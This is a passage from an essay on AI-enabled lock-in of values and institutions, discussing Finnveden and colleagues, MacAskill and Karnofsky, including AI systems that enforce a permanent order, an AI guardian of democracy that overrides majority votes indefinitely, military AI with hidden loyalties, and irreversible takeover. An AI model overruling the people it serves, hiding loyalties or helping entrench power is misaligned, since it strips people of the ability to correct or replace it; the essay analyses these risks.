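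The institution could avoid the risk by forbidding all ethical and philosophical argument. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few would do this, but think it would work, and they doubt that purely technological progress would cause much drift. But technological progress is hard to separate from philosophy. An engineer who wants to build a new kind of mind, for example, has to decide somehow whether it would feel anything, which is a philosophical question. An institution that banned technological progress as well would give up its best means of leaving Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

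Using minds of very different designs would make shared mistakes less likely, but it would also make it harder to be sure that they all held the same values, which was the purpose of using copies. Better still, the institution could let many different people and machines argue freely about what its values mean, for as long as they needed. They would probably find most of their errors eventually. But they might also conclude that the values themselves were wrong, so founders who allowed this would have to accept that their order might not last.

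### A bad order could last just as long

These methods would work for almost any set of values, so an order's stability would not show that it was good. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asks what would have happened if people had trained advanced AI in the 1960s. Such an AI would have absorbed moral defects that many people at the time did not regard as defects. In 1967, sixteen American states still made it a crime for a black person and a white person to marry. An institution that accurately enforced the majority opinion of that time would have been stable but morally wrong.

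MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may already have begun a successful lock-in. Their constitution has preserved some liberal values for over two centuries, and if America leads in superintelligence, AI could enforce institutions based on those values for far longer. But Americans have kept the constitution partly by changing it. The 1787 version protected slavery, and it took amendments to abolish slavery and give women the vote nationwide. Madison owned slaves, so his views would have been a poor guide to these improvements.

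Finnveden and colleagues accept that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. They suggest making an institution stable against all but a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This is the most attractive form of lock-in, because citizens living under it could still have abolished slavery or the marriage laws.

Someone would still have to decide what counts as a genuine vote. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that if persuasive AI becomes common, the systems people talk to most might determine nearly all their beliefs. An AI that guarded democracy would have to judge when persuasion had gone too far, and nobody could vote to replace it. It would also have to decide what to do if a majority voted to abolish elections. If it followed the German constitution and refused, it would be overruling the people on that question for as long as it existed.

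### Who would set it up?

A worldwide lock-in requires either one dominant power or an agreement among several. MacAskill thinks a dominant power is fairly likely, because a small lead could grow quickly once AI speeds up research. But, as with Amodei's coalition, the lead would last only if rivals could not copy the advances behind it.

AI might also make agreements easier. States often fail to reach bargains that would benefit both sides because neither can trust the other to keep its word. Two countries could in principle build all their military and police systems to obey a treaty, then inspect each other's systems. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a country could bind itself irrevocably on its own, for example to retaliate against a nuclear attack even if doing so harmed its own people. But neither side of a treaty would have much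 reason to hand over its army until inspectors understood the other side's AI well enough to find any hidden loyalties.

Some rulers would surely want to use AI to make their power or creed permanent. Many have tried with much cruder tools, and longer lives would give them a selfish reason as well. Holden Karnofsky mentions a less sinister motive in *Weak Point in "Most Important Century": Lock-in* (2021). He expects progress to slow eventually as people run out of things to improve, and a government that sees little left to gain from change may prefer to keep things as they are.

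Finnveden and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect lock-in, one that extends the problem with Fukuyama's cycle to every society. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that nobody can leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. A society that kept reducing that chance fast enough could remain open forever. But it would have to prevent every irreversible takeover indefinitely, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society able to do that has already made at least one thing about itself permanent.
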